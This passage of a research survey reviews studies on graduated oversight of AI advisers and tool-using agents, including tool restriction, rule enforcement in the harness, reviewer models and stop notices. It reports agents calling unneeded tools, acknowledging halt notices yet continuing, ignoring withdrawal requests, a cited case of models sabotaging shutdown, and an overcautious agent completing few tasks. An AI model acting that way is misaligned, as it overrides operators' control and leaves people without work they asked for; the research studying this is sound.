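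In the main experiment, 1,096 online workers each assessed 50 defendants on a scale from 0% to 100%. Noti and Chen gave each final estimate a linear score and a quadratic score. If a person gives a risk of 30% and the defendant does break the terms, the error is 0.7, so the linear score is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 and the quadratic score is 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. The last column shows how often people adopted the algorithm's exact estimate when it differed from their own.

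| When the advice appeared | Participants | Linear score | Quadratic score | Advice adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 258 | 0.560 | 0.719 | – |
| At random | 200 | 0.578 | 0.755 | 68.3% |
| Always | 220 | 0.578 | 0.770 | 30.5% |
| When the program chose | 218 | 0.622 | 0.781 | 73.5% |
| Only when the algorithm was more accurate | 200 | 0.653 | 0.825 | 72.3% |

The program showed advice in 37% of cases and scored significantly better than constant advice on both measures, though the difference on the quadratic measure is small. The algorithm alone scored about 0.60 and 0.80, so people with selective advice did better than it on one measure and worse on the other. Random advice did no better than constant advice; the timing therefore mattered, not just the smaller amount of advice. The condition in the last row requires knowing the outcome in advance, so it is an upper limit on what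 better timing could achieve.

Among people who received advice at random, those who happened to see less of it followed it more closely. Noti and Chen call this the scarcity effect, but they caution that their design doesn't isolate the cause of the large gap between constant and occasional advice. If the effect is real, an overseer who withholds most advice has to be more careful about the advice they do show, because people will be more likely to follow it even when it's wrong.

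Constant advice also changed people's first estimates. The algorithm never gave a risk of zero, and people who always saw its estimates almost stopped giving zero too. People without advice chose zero in 10.5% of cases, and these estimates were more accurate than their estimates overall. People given selective advice chose zero in 11.0% of cases, so they kept a skill that the algorithm lacked.

Selective advice gave a better average result, but it also changed the kind of error people made. Noti and Chen counted estimates above 30% as high risk. With selective advice, people wrongly rated 22.9% of the defendants who did not break the terms as high risk, compared with 38.0% under constant advice. But they missed 51.4% of the defendants who did break the terms, compared with 41.8%. About a third of the defendants in the experiment broke the terms, so for every 1,000 defendants, selective advice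 avoids about 102 false alarms and adds about 31 misses. At that cut-off, constant advice would be better if a miss did more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm.

The participants weren't judges, and each had to commit to an estimate before any advice appeared. The program relies on that estimate, so it couldn't work the same way for a buyer who opens the agent's recommendation first.

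### Taking account of whether people will listen

Noti and Chen's program predicts whether the advice is more accurate than the person, but not whether the person will accept it. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2022) describes TeamRules, a method that does predict acceptance and gives its advice as short if-then rules that an expert can inspect.

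TeamRules uses a model of how likely the person is to accept advice that contradicts their own judgement. People who are confident in their first decision accept such advice less often, so the model uses their reported confidence. The method also charges a cost α each time the advice contradicts the person, who then has to spend time working out which view is right. A wrong decision costs 1. For a yes-or-no decision, the loss function implies that contradicting the person is worthwhile if

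p(2q − 1) > α

where p is the probability that the person accepts the advice and q is the probability that it is right. Suppose that the agent has a 0.8 probability of being right about an order and α is 0.4. If the buyer would accept the advice with probability 0.9, the expected benefit is 0.54 and the agent should speak up. At 0.6 the benefit is only 0.36, and the agent should leave the buyer alone.

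Wolczynski and colleagues tested TeamRules on simulated people, using several datasets. The table shows the share of wrong decisions on a set of loan applications when contradicting the person carries no penalty. The method that always gives advice learns rules optimized only for accuracy.

| Where the simulated person accepts advice | No advice | Constant advice | TeamRules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only where their own judgement is weak | 0.229 | 0.100 | 0.111 |
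| Mostly where it is weak, sometimes where it is strong | 0.229 | 0.241 | 0.211 |
| Only where it is strong | 0.220 | 0.412 | 0.220 |

The first row shows the case where constant advice is optimal. A person who accepts only advice that improves the decision, and who loses nothing by considering the rest, can't be worse off for hearing more. Selecting which advice to give can't help such a person, and may withhold something useful. Constant advice had the lowest loss in this case on three of the five datasets. TeamRules did better on the other two because it also adapts the content of its rules to the person.

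In the last row, the simulated people accept advice exactly where they don't need it. TeamRules correctly gave none, while constant advice nearly doubled their errors. Real people probably fall in between, and TeamRules has only a modest advantage in the middle row. These results also assume the overseer knows perfectly when each person will accept advice.

*Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to a series of decisions. At each step, the agent can recommend an action or *defer*, which here means saying nothing and letting the person act as usual. The person follows recommendation a in state s with probability θ(s, a), the *adherence level*. This level may be lower for unusual actions than for familiar ones.

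The best recommendation can therefore differ from the best action. Suppose a new supplier is worth 10 to the company, an approved supplier is worth 8, and whatever the buyer would otherwise choose is worth 2. If the buyer accepts the new supplier 40% of the time and the approved one 90% of the time, the expected values are

recommend the new supplier: 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2

recommend the approved supplier: 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 2 = 7.4

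An adviser that ignored adherence would recommend the new supplier and usually achieve nothing.

Chen and colleagues penalize the agent by β for each recommendation to keep it from advising at every step. They prove that the agent then advises only in states where advising now, and advising as well as possible afterwards, is worth at least β more than giving no advice from that point on. A designer who finds β hard to choose can instead set a budget, such as an average of three recommendations per task.

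The experiments tested the method on simulated players of a simple version of *Flappy Bird*, in which a bird collects stars and avoids walls. One player went for the stars and the other avoided the walls. With β = 0.3, the agent mostly left the first player alone where there were only stars, and the second where there were mainly walls. The experiments mainly measured how quickly the algorithms learned, so they don't show how much real players would gain from selective advice.

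### Offering a set of options

These methods can be sophisticated about timing, but the overseer still either passes on a recommendation or withholds it. The scheme is binary because withholding a recommendation leaves the person to decide alone, as an override does. To narrow the advice, the overseer has to make the agent's recommendation less specific while leaving the agent some influence, as when a language model gives a partial answer.

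One way to limit the advice a decision-maker receives is to replace a single recommendation with a short list. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez tested this with image recognition in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023). People assigned each image to one of 16 categories, after a classifier had removed the categories it rated unlikely.

In this method, called *conformal prediction*, the designer uses images whose correct category is known to set a probability cut-off. The cut-off is set so that the list of categories shown to the person contains the correct one in a chosen share of cases, such as 95%. If the classifier gives an image a probability of 0.55 of showing a dog, 0.30 of showing a cat and 0.10 of showing a bear, the person sees "dog" and "cat" with a cut-off of 0.25, and also "bear" with a cut-off of 0.08.

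If the person has to choose from the list, the probability of a correct answer is

P(list contains the correct category) × P(person picks it, given that it is there)

When a classifier gives a person a shorter list of possible categories for an image, the list is less likely to include the correct one, but the person is more likely to pick it if it is there. If the list includes the correct category 95% of the time, and the person picks it in 90% of those cases, they are right 85.5% of the time. The length of the list also depends on the image. If the image is easy to classify, the list may contain only one category, so the classifier in effect decides. A harder image leaves the person several categories to choose from.

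The study collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people. Working alone, people were right 76.0% of the time and the classifier 84.8%. Some participants had to choose from a list of categories, while others could also select "Other" and pick any category. Those restricted to the list were consistently more accurate across the useful range of cut-offs, even though they were certain to fail whenever the list left out the correct category. Participants who could select "Other" evidently didn't use it well enough to offset the extra mistakes it allowed.

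The strict list is a problem for oversight because it restricts the person as well as the agent, and lets the agent rule out answers. It doesn't suit a company that wants the buyer to act as a check on the agent, because the buyer couldn't reject a list of three bad suppliers. The strict list would also conflict with a duty to let people disregard a system's output, such as the one in the EU's AI Act. The version with "Other" lets the person reject the agent's options, but it was less accurate than the strict list.

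Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, applied strict lists to a task with many steps. In their game, a wildfire spreads across a grid of 100 tiles, and at each step the player puts out one burning tile. An AI agent scores every burning tile from 0 to 1, and the player may choose only tiles that score within ε of the best. If ε is 0.1 and four tiles score 1.00, 0.95, 0.85 and 0.20, the player can choose either of the first two. At ε = 0 the agent in effect decides, and at ε = 1 the player can choose any burning tile. The system also adds a small random amount to the scores of all but the best tile, so that results change smoothly with ε.

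In 16,000 games with 1,600 participants, the best setting was around 0.1. Players with the narrowed choice had an average reward 29.65% better than unaided players and 2.31% better than the agent alone. The reward is minus the number of tiles that catch fire, so for every 100 tiles lost by unaided players, the agent alone lost about 72 and the narrowed players about 70. The middle option beat both extremes, but letting the agent play alone would have achieved most of the improvement over unaided players.

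Straitouri and colleagues used one value of ε for the whole game, but the number of options still varied with the state because the agent's scores were closer together in some states than in others. They suggest that a separate ε for each state might work better. A company would also have to find the right value for its own staff. The study did this with an algorithm that tests the midpoints of several ranges of ε, drops the ranges that do clearly worse and divides the others in half. This takes thousands of trials, which is practical in a game but may not be with real purchases.

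Higher average accuracy can also conceal harm to particular decisions. Suppose a buyer makes 76 correct decisions out of 100 alone and 85 with a list. The list may have corrected 14 mistakes and caused 5 by leaving out an option the buyer would rightly have chosen. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) describes a way to keep the frequency of such failures below a limit the designer sets. It reports a trade-off between this limit and accuracy, based on answers from two studies with people, so a company that wants fewer of these failures may have to accept more mistakes overall.

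### Collision advisories for pilots

An adviser can also narrow a choice by ruling out dangerous options and leaving the rest open. The aircraft collision-avoidance system TCAS II either does this or gives a direct instruction, depending on the situation, as in a graduated scheme. When a nearby aircraft becomes a threat, TCAS II issues a *resolution advisory*. If the aircraft's present climb or descent is safe but a change could cause a collision, the advisory is *preventive* and rules out certain vertical speeds. If the present vertical speed is not safe, the advisory is *corrective* and directs a manoeuvre, such as a climb.

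Pilots can usually comply with a preventive advisory by continuing as before, so a high compliance rate would be weak evidence that they understood it. Corrective advisories require a quick response, and some pilots have responded wrongly. One advisory used to say "adjust vertical speed", which meant reducing the rate of climb or descent. Some crews increased it instead, and version 7.1 of the system replaced the phrase with an instruction to level off. Advice that needs interpretation can be more dangerous than a plain command when a person has only seconds to act.

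Pilots may also receive conflicting advice. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend, although its TCAS advisory was to climb. The other crew followed its TCAS advisory to descend. The TCAS advisories were specific and correct, but they depended on both crews following them.

### Confidence that separates right from wrong

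To decide which advice to withhold or narrow, an overseer needs to know which recommendations are doubtful, and an adviser's overall accuracy doesn't reveal this. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) studied *metacognitive sensitivity*, or how well an adviser's confidence separates its correct answers from its wrong ones. They measured it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer was given with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means that confidence does no better than chance at telling them apart, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly.

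Sensitivity is different from calibration. An adviser that is right 66% of the time and always reports a confidence of 66% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to reject.

In the experiment, 110 people watched coloured dots move down a screen and judged which of four colours was the most common. They then saw the answer and confidence of one of five AI advisers and could revise their own answer before learning the correct one. Each person did this 100 times.

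| Adviser's accuracy | Adviser's sensitivity | Person's accuracy before advice | Person's accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.78 |

The least accurate adviser led to better decisions than three of the more accurate ones. Someone who can tell when the adviser is right can follow it in those cases and use their own judgement in the others. If the two make mistakes independently, the best possible accuracy with the last adviser is about

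0.55 + 0.45 × 0.57 = 0.81

and the participants came close to it. With the first adviser, whose confidence was useless, the best policy was to follow it every time for an accuracy of 0.66, which is about what people achieved.

In Li and Steyvers' mathematical model, a less accurate adviser can be the better choice only for someone whose own judgement has some value. Anyone else should always follow the advice, so only its accuracy matters. A new employee who knows nothing about pumps would therefore need the most accurate adviser, while an experienced buyer might do better with a less accurate one whose doubts are reliable.

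A sensitivity of 0.99 is also an extreme value, and each adviser had only 21 to 23 participants. When Li and Steyvers compared 102 variants of language models on a reading test, the more accurate ones generally had higher sensitivity, with a correlation of 0.84. The correlation is not perfect, so a company should measure an adviser's sensitivity before using its confidence to decide which advice to show.

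## Restricting, warning and blocking tool-using agents

A careful person can catch a mistake in advice before acting on it, but when a language model uses tools, its mistakes can take effect at once. The overseer then has to control what the agent does as well as what it recommends.

A language model only produces text, so the purchasing agent looks up the price of a pump by writing a *tool call*, which contains a tool's name and the details the tool needs, such as a part number. A program around the model, the *harness*, runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model then writes another call or its final answer. The sequence of calls and results is the agent's *trace*.

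Every action passes through the harness, so the overseer can intervene at several points. Before the session, the overseer can choose which tools the agent has. Before each call, it can check the request, then run, change or refuse it. During the run, it can add a message to the text the model reads, or stop the harness from making further calls.

Some of these interventions depend on the agent's cooperation. An agent instructed not to use the payment tool could still call it, but if the company removes the tool from the harness, any call to it will fail. Designers may describe both as restricting the agent's tools, so a reviewer should ask which one they mean.

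### Narrowing the tools before a session

Agents often read more data than a task requires. *OVERACT* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 720 requests in eight areas, including banking, healthcare and travel. Each area has six tools that read personal data. For every request, the benchmark specifies the smallest set of tools that would satisfy its literal wording. For "Give me an update on my finances", that set contains only the tool that reads the current account balance. One agent also retrieved the savings balance, the transactions, the cards and the account holder's details.

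All seven models tested called more tools than they needed. The researchers then added different instructions to the prompt. The table shows averages across the models. The last column is the first minus the second, because every tool the agent calls is either required or unneeded.

| Instruction to the agent | Tools called per required tool | Share of required tools called | Unneeded tools per required tool |
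|---|---|---|---|
| No added instruction | 1.72 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Use only the tools on an exact list | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Do only what the user explicitly asked | 1.42 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Access as little data as possible | 1.18 | 0.86 | 0.32 |
| First state what the user is asking for | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Ask a question if the request is ambiguous | 1.09 | 0.74 | 0.35 |

An exact list of permitted tools removed almost all the unneeded calls without making the agents miss more of the required ones. The list was only text in the prompt, so the agents could have ignored it, but they rarely did. The second column, which the paper calls task completion, doesn't measure whether the agent used the tools correctly or answered the question.

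The lists came from the benchmark's own answer key, which a real overseer doesn't have. When Zhang and colleagues added spare tools to the lists, excess calls rose roughly in proportion to the number of spares, so a list that is merely shorter than the full set gives limited protection. Unlike Gu and Zhu's maximally permissive supervisor, which forbids only what it must for safety, an exact list permits only what the task requires, so whoever writes it has to know the task in advance.

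Which tools the overseer removes matters more than how many. When the researchers enlarged the set from 24 to 36 tools, mostly with tools from unrelated areas, the number of tools called per required tool barely changed, from 1.97 to 2.00. In a separate test with two models and less precise requests, where all the extra tools came from the same area, the figure was 3.60 with ten tools, 4.21 with 15 and 4.17 with 20. A company gains little by taking the travel-booking tool away from an agent that answers questions about invoices, but more by removing a closely related tool the agent doesn't need, such as the one that reads suppliers' bank details.

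Zhang and colleagues explain the excess calls with a threshold like the one for a binary overseer. Let c⁻ be the cost of leaving out a tool the task needs and c⁺ the cost of calling one it doesn't need. The agent should call a tool if the probability that the task needs it is above

c⁺ / (c⁻ + c⁺)

If the agent behaves as though missing a useful call were nine times as bad as making an unnecessary one, it calls every tool with more than a 10% chance of being useful. A hospital that wants to protect patients' records would set a much higher threshold. The researchers offer this weighting as an interpretation and don't claim to have found such a calculation inside the models.

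The agents called almost exactly the right tools for precise requests but 2.7 times as many as necessary for vague ones. An exact list of tools is therefore most useful for vague requests, but such a list is also hardest to write for these requests and may be too strict. Someone who asks for an update on their finances, for example, may be glad to see the savings balance too. People who reviewed 340 of the unneeded calls said they would not have wanted 71% of them and would have wanted 12%. They wanted none of the extra calls for precise requests and 16% of those for vague ones.

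A question could clarify a vague request, but the benchmark understates the value of asking. When a travel assistant responded to "Help me with my trip stuff" by asking which aspect the user meant, it received no reply, so it called no tools and scored zero. In the tests of CATWAY, by contrast, every question received a scripted reply. The low figure of 0.74 is therefore partly due to the lack of a second turn, though a real user who doesn't answer would cause the same failure.

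If nobody can supply an exact list, the agent can try to narrow its own plan. In a method called SelfAudit, the agent lists the calls it intends to make, links each one to specific words in the request and removes those it can't justify. The researchers tested the parts of this method separately on four models, using moderately precise and vague requests:

| Method | Tools called per required tool | Share of required tools called |
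|---|---|---|
| No self-check | 2.28 | 0.94 |
| Justify each call, remove none | 2.42 | 0.96 |
| Remove calls without justifying the rest | 1.74 | 0.91 |
| Justify and remove | 1.68 | 0.89 |

Asking the agents for reasons made the excess slightly worse. When a user asked for the latest on their social media, one agent justified reading the account settings by saying that the words "my social media" could include them. The reduction came from the instruction to remove calls. A single sentence telling the agent to call only the tools strictly required cut the ratio by 24%, compared with 26% for the whole procedure.

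### Blocking a call and warning the agent

A list of tools can't express that one call is acceptable only after another. For example, the purchasing agent may pay an invoice only after someone has confirmed the delivery. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) expresses such rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. A program adds each proposed call to the trace so far and checks whether the call would break a rule.

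The program can block a payment that comes before the confirmation, because nothing the agent does later could correct the sequence. It can't enforce a rule that every order must eventually have a delivery check, because the agent could still do the check later, so it evaluates this rule only after the run has ended. An overseer that inspects calls one at a time can prevent a forbidden action but may not detect an omission until the work is finished.

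Each rule has one of four severity levels:

| Level | What happens when a call breaks the rule |
|---|---|
| Tolerate | The call runs and the system logs a warning |
| Block and warn | The call doesn't run and the agent receives a warning, but if its very next call is identical, that call runs |
| Soft block | The call doesn't run and the agent may correct itself, but the run ends after a set number of blocked attempts |
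| Hard stop | The call doesn't run and the run ends immediately |

Block-and-warn lets the agent override a block by repeating its request, much as a computer user can click "delete anyway". This suits a rule that may be wrong in some cases, but not a rule against paying fraudulent suppliers, since the agent could still make the payment.

Elkoussy and Perez tested two of these levels on seven models, with 360 runs for each model and setting. The agents had to follow procedures of 2 to 50 calls, with branches and loops, using arithmetic tools with uninformative names. *Compliance* is the share of rules a run satisfied, weighted by importance. *Accuracy* is the share of runs with the correct final answer. Without enforcement, the system only scored the finished run. The soft block ended a run after three violations of the same rule.

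| Model | Compliance: no enforcement | Compliance: block and warn | Compliance: soft block | Accuracy: no enforcement | Accuracy: block and warn | Accuracy: soft block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 61.7% | 71.7% | 62.3% | 32.5% | 30.0% | 27.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 78.9% | 96.1% | 87.7% | 50.8% | 91.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 87.4% | 82.9% | 79.9% | 43.3% | 40.3% | 41.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 59.6% | 86.7% | 53.0% | 55.6% | 78.6% | 32.5% |
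| Qwen3.5 397B | 90.9% | 89.6% | 93.7% | 98.9% | 84.2% | 91.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.5% | 82.3% | 73.9% | 94.4% | 71.1% | 64.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 83.1% | 89.1% | 72.4% | 82.8% | 76.7% | 59.7% |
| Average | 76.4% | 85.5% | 74.7% | 65.5% | 67.4% | 52.4% |

Block-and-warn raised compliance in five of the seven models but accuracy in only two. Those two, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek V4 Flash, improved enough to raise average accuracy slightly. The soft block lowered accuracy in every model.

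Compliance and accuracy can move in opposite directions, as they did for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Without enforcement, it gave the right answer in 94% of runs but passed only 15% of the checks on the overall order of calls. With block-and-warn, it passed 66% of those checks, but its accuracy fell to 71%. Models in this experiment sometimes took shortcuts that can still lead to the right answer, such as making several calls at once when the procedure required them one by one.

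Whether enforcing a rule is worth the lost work depends on the rule. If the company only prefers that its agent check prices before stock levels, enforcing that order loses correct work for very little benefit. But the company has a reason to accept some unfinished tasks when the rule requires a confirmed delivery before payment, because paying too early is a mistake even if the amount is right.

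The agents seldom used their right to insist, repeating the blocked call after only about 2% of the warnings. But an agent can accept that a call is wrong without knowing which call would be right. Gemma 4 26B alone triggered roughly 96,000 of the 135,000 enforcement events, so it must often have replaced one forbidden call with another. It also made about ten more calls per run than it did without enforcement.

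Both settings block the same calls, but only the soft block ends the run after repeated violations. Average accuracy was 67% under block-and-warn and 52% under the soft block, which suggests that it is better to let an agent continue after a blocked call. However, the comparison favours block-and-warn because the soft block was an override with no fallback policy, so nobody took over when a run ended. In the purchasing company, three violations could send the order to the buyer, who would often complete it. The experiment doesn't show how a complete handover like this would have performed.

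Even so, the milder setting wasn't better for every model. Qwen3.5 397B had higher compliance and accuracy under the soft block than under block-and-warn, though its accuracy was highest with no enforcement. Elkoussy and Perez say they can't yet predict when enforcement will help. They also warn that ending a run mid-transaction can leave a system in an inconsistent state. If the overseer stops the purchasing agent after it cancels an order but before it places the replacement, the company has no pump on the way.

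The same rules can also be used to train the agent, which reduces the need to block calls later. Elkoussy and Perez trained a small model, Qwen3 4B, with a reward that combined compliance, correct answers and similarity to the ideal trace. On the full set of procedures, compliance rose from 56% to 78% and accuracy from 13% to 57%, while the average number of calls fell from about 50 to 9. Unlike enforcement, training improved both compliance and accuracy considerably, but the researchers tried it on only one model.

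### A reviewer that can pass, revise or abort

A fixed rule can identify a forbidden tool call, but it can't determine whether a permitted one is what the customer wanted. *No Action Without a NOD* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model to judge this. Its system, NOD, is for customer-service agents, such as those that change flights or exchange goods, and divides the work among a Navigator, an Operator and a Director.

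The Navigator keeps a written record of what the customer wants, which constraints apply and what remains to be done. The Operator talks to the customer and proposes tool calls. The Director reviews only calls that change something, such as a cancellation or a booking, and lets searches through without review. It can respond in three ways:

- PASS lets the call run.
- REVISE blocks the call and returns the task to the Navigator, which corrects its record before the Operator makes a new proposal.
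- ABORT blocks a revised call that the Director still considers unsafe.

In one test case, a customer wanted to exchange a camera for a waterproof one with the highest available resolution. An agent without a reviewer changed the order before telling the customer which model it had chosen or what it cost. Yang and colleagues classify this as a policy violation. A reviewer could return the proposed change and have the agent get the customer's agreement first, so the exchange could still go ahead.

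The tests used simulated customers of an online shop and an airline. In most tests, the Director was GPT-5.1, a stronger model than the open-weight ones in the other two roles. *Precision* here is the share of executed changes that were correct. The table gives averages over four agents from the Qwen3 family.

| System | Shop: tasks completed | Shop: precision | Airline: tasks completed | Airline: precision |
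|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent without a reviewer | 41.2% | 77.4% | 35.2% | 82.0% |
| Written record, no reviewer | 50.0% | 78.1% | 39.3% | 82.5% |
| Reviewer with PASS and REVISE | 55.2% | 79.8% | 46.5% | 90.1% |
| Reviewer with PASS, REVISE and ABORT | 53.4% | 87.4% | 43.7% | 91.5% |
| As above, but with a reviewer no stronger than the agent | 48.8% | 78.8% | 39.8% | 88.2% |

Most of the reviewer's contribution to task completion came from revision. Adding ABORT made the executed actions more reliable, especially in the shop, but slightly fewer tasks succeeded. A reviewer no stronger than the agent barely improved on the written record in the shop, and at the airline it improved precision but hardly changed task completion. A middle option that returns work for correction needs a reviewer who can recognise the errors in that work.

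Yang and colleagues also tested whether the benefit came just from consulting a stronger model. They ran a variant in which GPT-5.1 rewrote the task record at the points where it would otherwise have asked for a revision, without telling the agent that anything was wrong. The agents completed 52.9% of the shop tasks and 39.2% of the airline tasks, compared with 55.2% and 46.5% when the reviewer explicitly requested revisions. Explicit correction therefore helped, and it helped much more on the airline tasks.

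The cost of adding ABORT depended on the agent. The paper reports both precision and the share of required changes that the agent made correctly. Together, these give approximate numbers of correct and wrong changes for every 100 that the shop tasks required:

| Agent | Without ABORT: correct | Without ABORT: wrong | With ABORT: correct | With ABORT: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 80 | 15 | 79 | 7 |
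| Qwen3 8B | 64 | 30 | 49 | 8 |

ABORT removed about half of the larger agent's wrong changes and hardly any of its correct ones. It removed 22 of the smaller agent's wrong changes but also 15 correct ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong change does at least about two thirds as much harm as a missing correct one. A wrongly cancelled flight probably does that much harm, but a wrong delivery address that the customer can easily correct may do less harm than an exchange that never happens.

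ABORT also often came late. In 94% of the shop runs and 71% of the airline runs in which the Director used it, the agent had already made at least one wrong change. Blocking the next call prevents further damage but doesn't undo mistakes the Director already let through.

Yang and colleagues tested how much the Director's strictness matters by comparing three review policies (Conservative, Balanced and Strict) with Qwen3 14B as the agent. Under stricter policies, the Director passed fewer calls and aborted more, while the share of revisions changed relatively little. On the shop tasks, precision rose steadily with strictness and task completion fell. On the airline tasks, Strict had the highest precision but Balanced had the highest completion rate.

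Under Yao's rule, an overseer that only became more worried about allowing bad actions would use its middle option more often. A roughly constant share of revisions is consistent with both thresholds having risen together. Making a reviewer stricter to get more corrections may therefore mostly produce more refusals.

A very cautious agent can make very few wrong changes and still be of little use. When GPT-5.1 was told to hold back whenever it was uncertain, 96.5% of its changes in the shop were correct, but it completed only 25.4% of the tasks, compared with 60.8% without that instruction. When GPT-5.1 filled all three NOD roles, 91.5% of the changes were correct and it completed 69.3% of the tasks. Reviewing particular actions thus worked better than a general instruction to hold back when in doubt.

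The experiments show what an override adds to a scheme that already has a middle option. They don't include a Director that can only pass or abort, so they don't show how much a middle option improves on an override alone, which the purchasing company would need to know. Testing such a Director would also separate the two effects of REVISE, which prevents a questionable call and gives the agent another chance.

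### Requests that an agent can ignore

The harness enforces the blocks in AgentLTL and NOD. An overseer that doesn't control the harness can only ask the agent to comply. The owner of a database, for example, may have no access to the software that runs another company's agent. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tests a standard notice that a server can show to such an agent. The notice can tell the agent to withdraw (*deny*), slow down (*throttle*), proceed with an advisory in mind (*warn*) or stop work already in progress (*halt*). None of these prevents the agent from continuing.

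In the main test, agents had to log in to a server and report how full its disk was. Munirathinam gave five models each of the three entry notices 20 times and also ran trials without a notice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o mini obeyed every request to withdraw, GPT-4o obeyed 15, and Gemini 2.5 Flash obeyed 11. Llama 3.3 70B mostly did not register the notices.

The milder notices, throttle and warn, had no visible effect. No agent withdrew after seeing one, so the agents did distinguish them from a request to leave. But agents ran about as many commands under the throttle notice as without any notice, and none said it would slow down. In 100 trials with a warning, no agent passed the warning on to its operator. The agents either left or carried on as usual, although the standard has three levels of notice.

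The throttle test was weak because checking a disk usually takes a single command, which leaves nothing to slow down. Gemini ran just one command in 19 of 20 trials with the throttle notice and in 19 of 20 without a notice. The notices also differed only in the directive. A specific limit, such as five commands a minute, might have had more effect on a longer task. The result for warnings is harder to attribute to the test's design, because an agent could easily have mentioned the notice in its report.

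A notice can also conflict with the agent's other instructions. In a smaller test, Munirathinam told the agents that the server's owner had authorised the check. GPT-4o then went ahead in four of five trials despite the request to withdraw, while GPT-4o mini still withdrew in all five. Going ahead is reasonable if the authorisation is genuine, but the agent's only evidence of that was the text of its instructions.

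Requests to stop were less reliable once the agents had started work. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had to check a server's disk, memory and load, and received a halt notice after their first or second command. None stopped in 40 trials. No agent mentioned the notice when it appeared in the output of a command. When it appeared as a message in the conversation, every agent acknowledged it but then ran about 2.5 more commands on average. Overseers therefore shouldn't take an acknowledgement as evidence that an agent has complied.

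On the same task, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials, so the failure isn't common to all models. But Gemini was less likely than GPT-4o to withdraw at the start, so an overseer can't infer one kind of cooperation from another. Munirathinam relates the results to experiments by Schlatter and colleagues (2025), in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks. The agents in the server test completed the remaining steps without any such sabotage.

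An operator can also weakly restrict what an agent may say through instructions alone. Elkoussy and Perez asked three models where certain functions and classes were defined in 16 software projects. Under a strict version of the instructions, the models could state only what they had read in the files during that session, and had to say they didn't know if they hadn't found the answer.

A program then checked whether every file and function name in an answer had appeared in a file the agent had opened. The share of answers that passed rose from 0% to 3.7% for Qwen3.5 397B and from 1.6% to 13.1% for Gemma 4 31B. Most of the additional passes were refusals, which contain no names to check. For the larger Qwen model, 59% of answers under the strict instructions were correct but unsupported, so they broke the rule about how the model should find the answer.

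Munirathinam compared such requests with an enforced stop. A small program in the harness checked every tool result for the halt notice and ended the run before the model could respond. It stopped all 120 trials with six models, as its design guaranteed, and none of the 60 runs that had no notice. When the same notice was left to the agents, they stopped in only 28 of 120 trials. Gemini stopped in all 20 of its trials, while the other five models, including the newer Claude Sonnet 5, each stopped in at most 5 of 20.

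The harness can enforce milder measures in the same way. It can slow an agent down by holding each call for a minute before running it, and it can send warnings directly to the operator. The simulated tool results proposed in *MI9* don't need the agent's consent either.

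## What graduated modes ask of human overseers

A harness can hold a call or end a run without human help, but many middle modes need a person to send the order that the agent drafted, answer its question or decide when to lift a restriction. A middle mode can therefore seem sound as a design but fail in practice because people can't do their part.

### From noticing to acting

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides human oversight into monitoring and intervention. To monitor an agent, overseers must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need the authority, skill and willingness to act, and the intervention must be feasible in the time available.

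Every scheme requires all of this, but middle modes make several of the steps harder. For the buyer at the purchasing company, the difference looks like this:

| The buyer has to | With only allow and override | With middle modes as well |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the state | Is something wrong with this order? | What kind of thing is wrong, since the remedies differ? |
| Know the active mode | Is the agent in charge, or am I? | What can the agent still do at the moment? |
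| Choose a response | Take over or not? | Take over, restrict, ask, delay or do nothing? |
| Act in time | Start the handover early enough | Also leave time to take over if the milder response fails |

How much of this work a person does depends on who sets the mode. If a program restricts the agent automatically, the buyer mainly has to know that it has done so. If the buyer sets the mode for each order, he has to do all four steps himself. The company could also have him write rules in advance, so he makes most of the choices once, without time pressure.

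### Letting people write the rules

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether such rules help. In August 2026, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day of e-mail, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions. The user's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond the tasks, such as attempts to buy a lounge pass, read private messages and post publicly that the user was travelling.

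One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a language model had reviewed the actions beforehand, letting eight run and passing ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. People in the third group wrote their own rules before the day began, choosing whether the assistant should act automatically, ask first or never act in each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Five harmless actions, such as adding the trip to the calendar, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

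| | Approve every action | Automatic review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach stopped | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Decisions during the day | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

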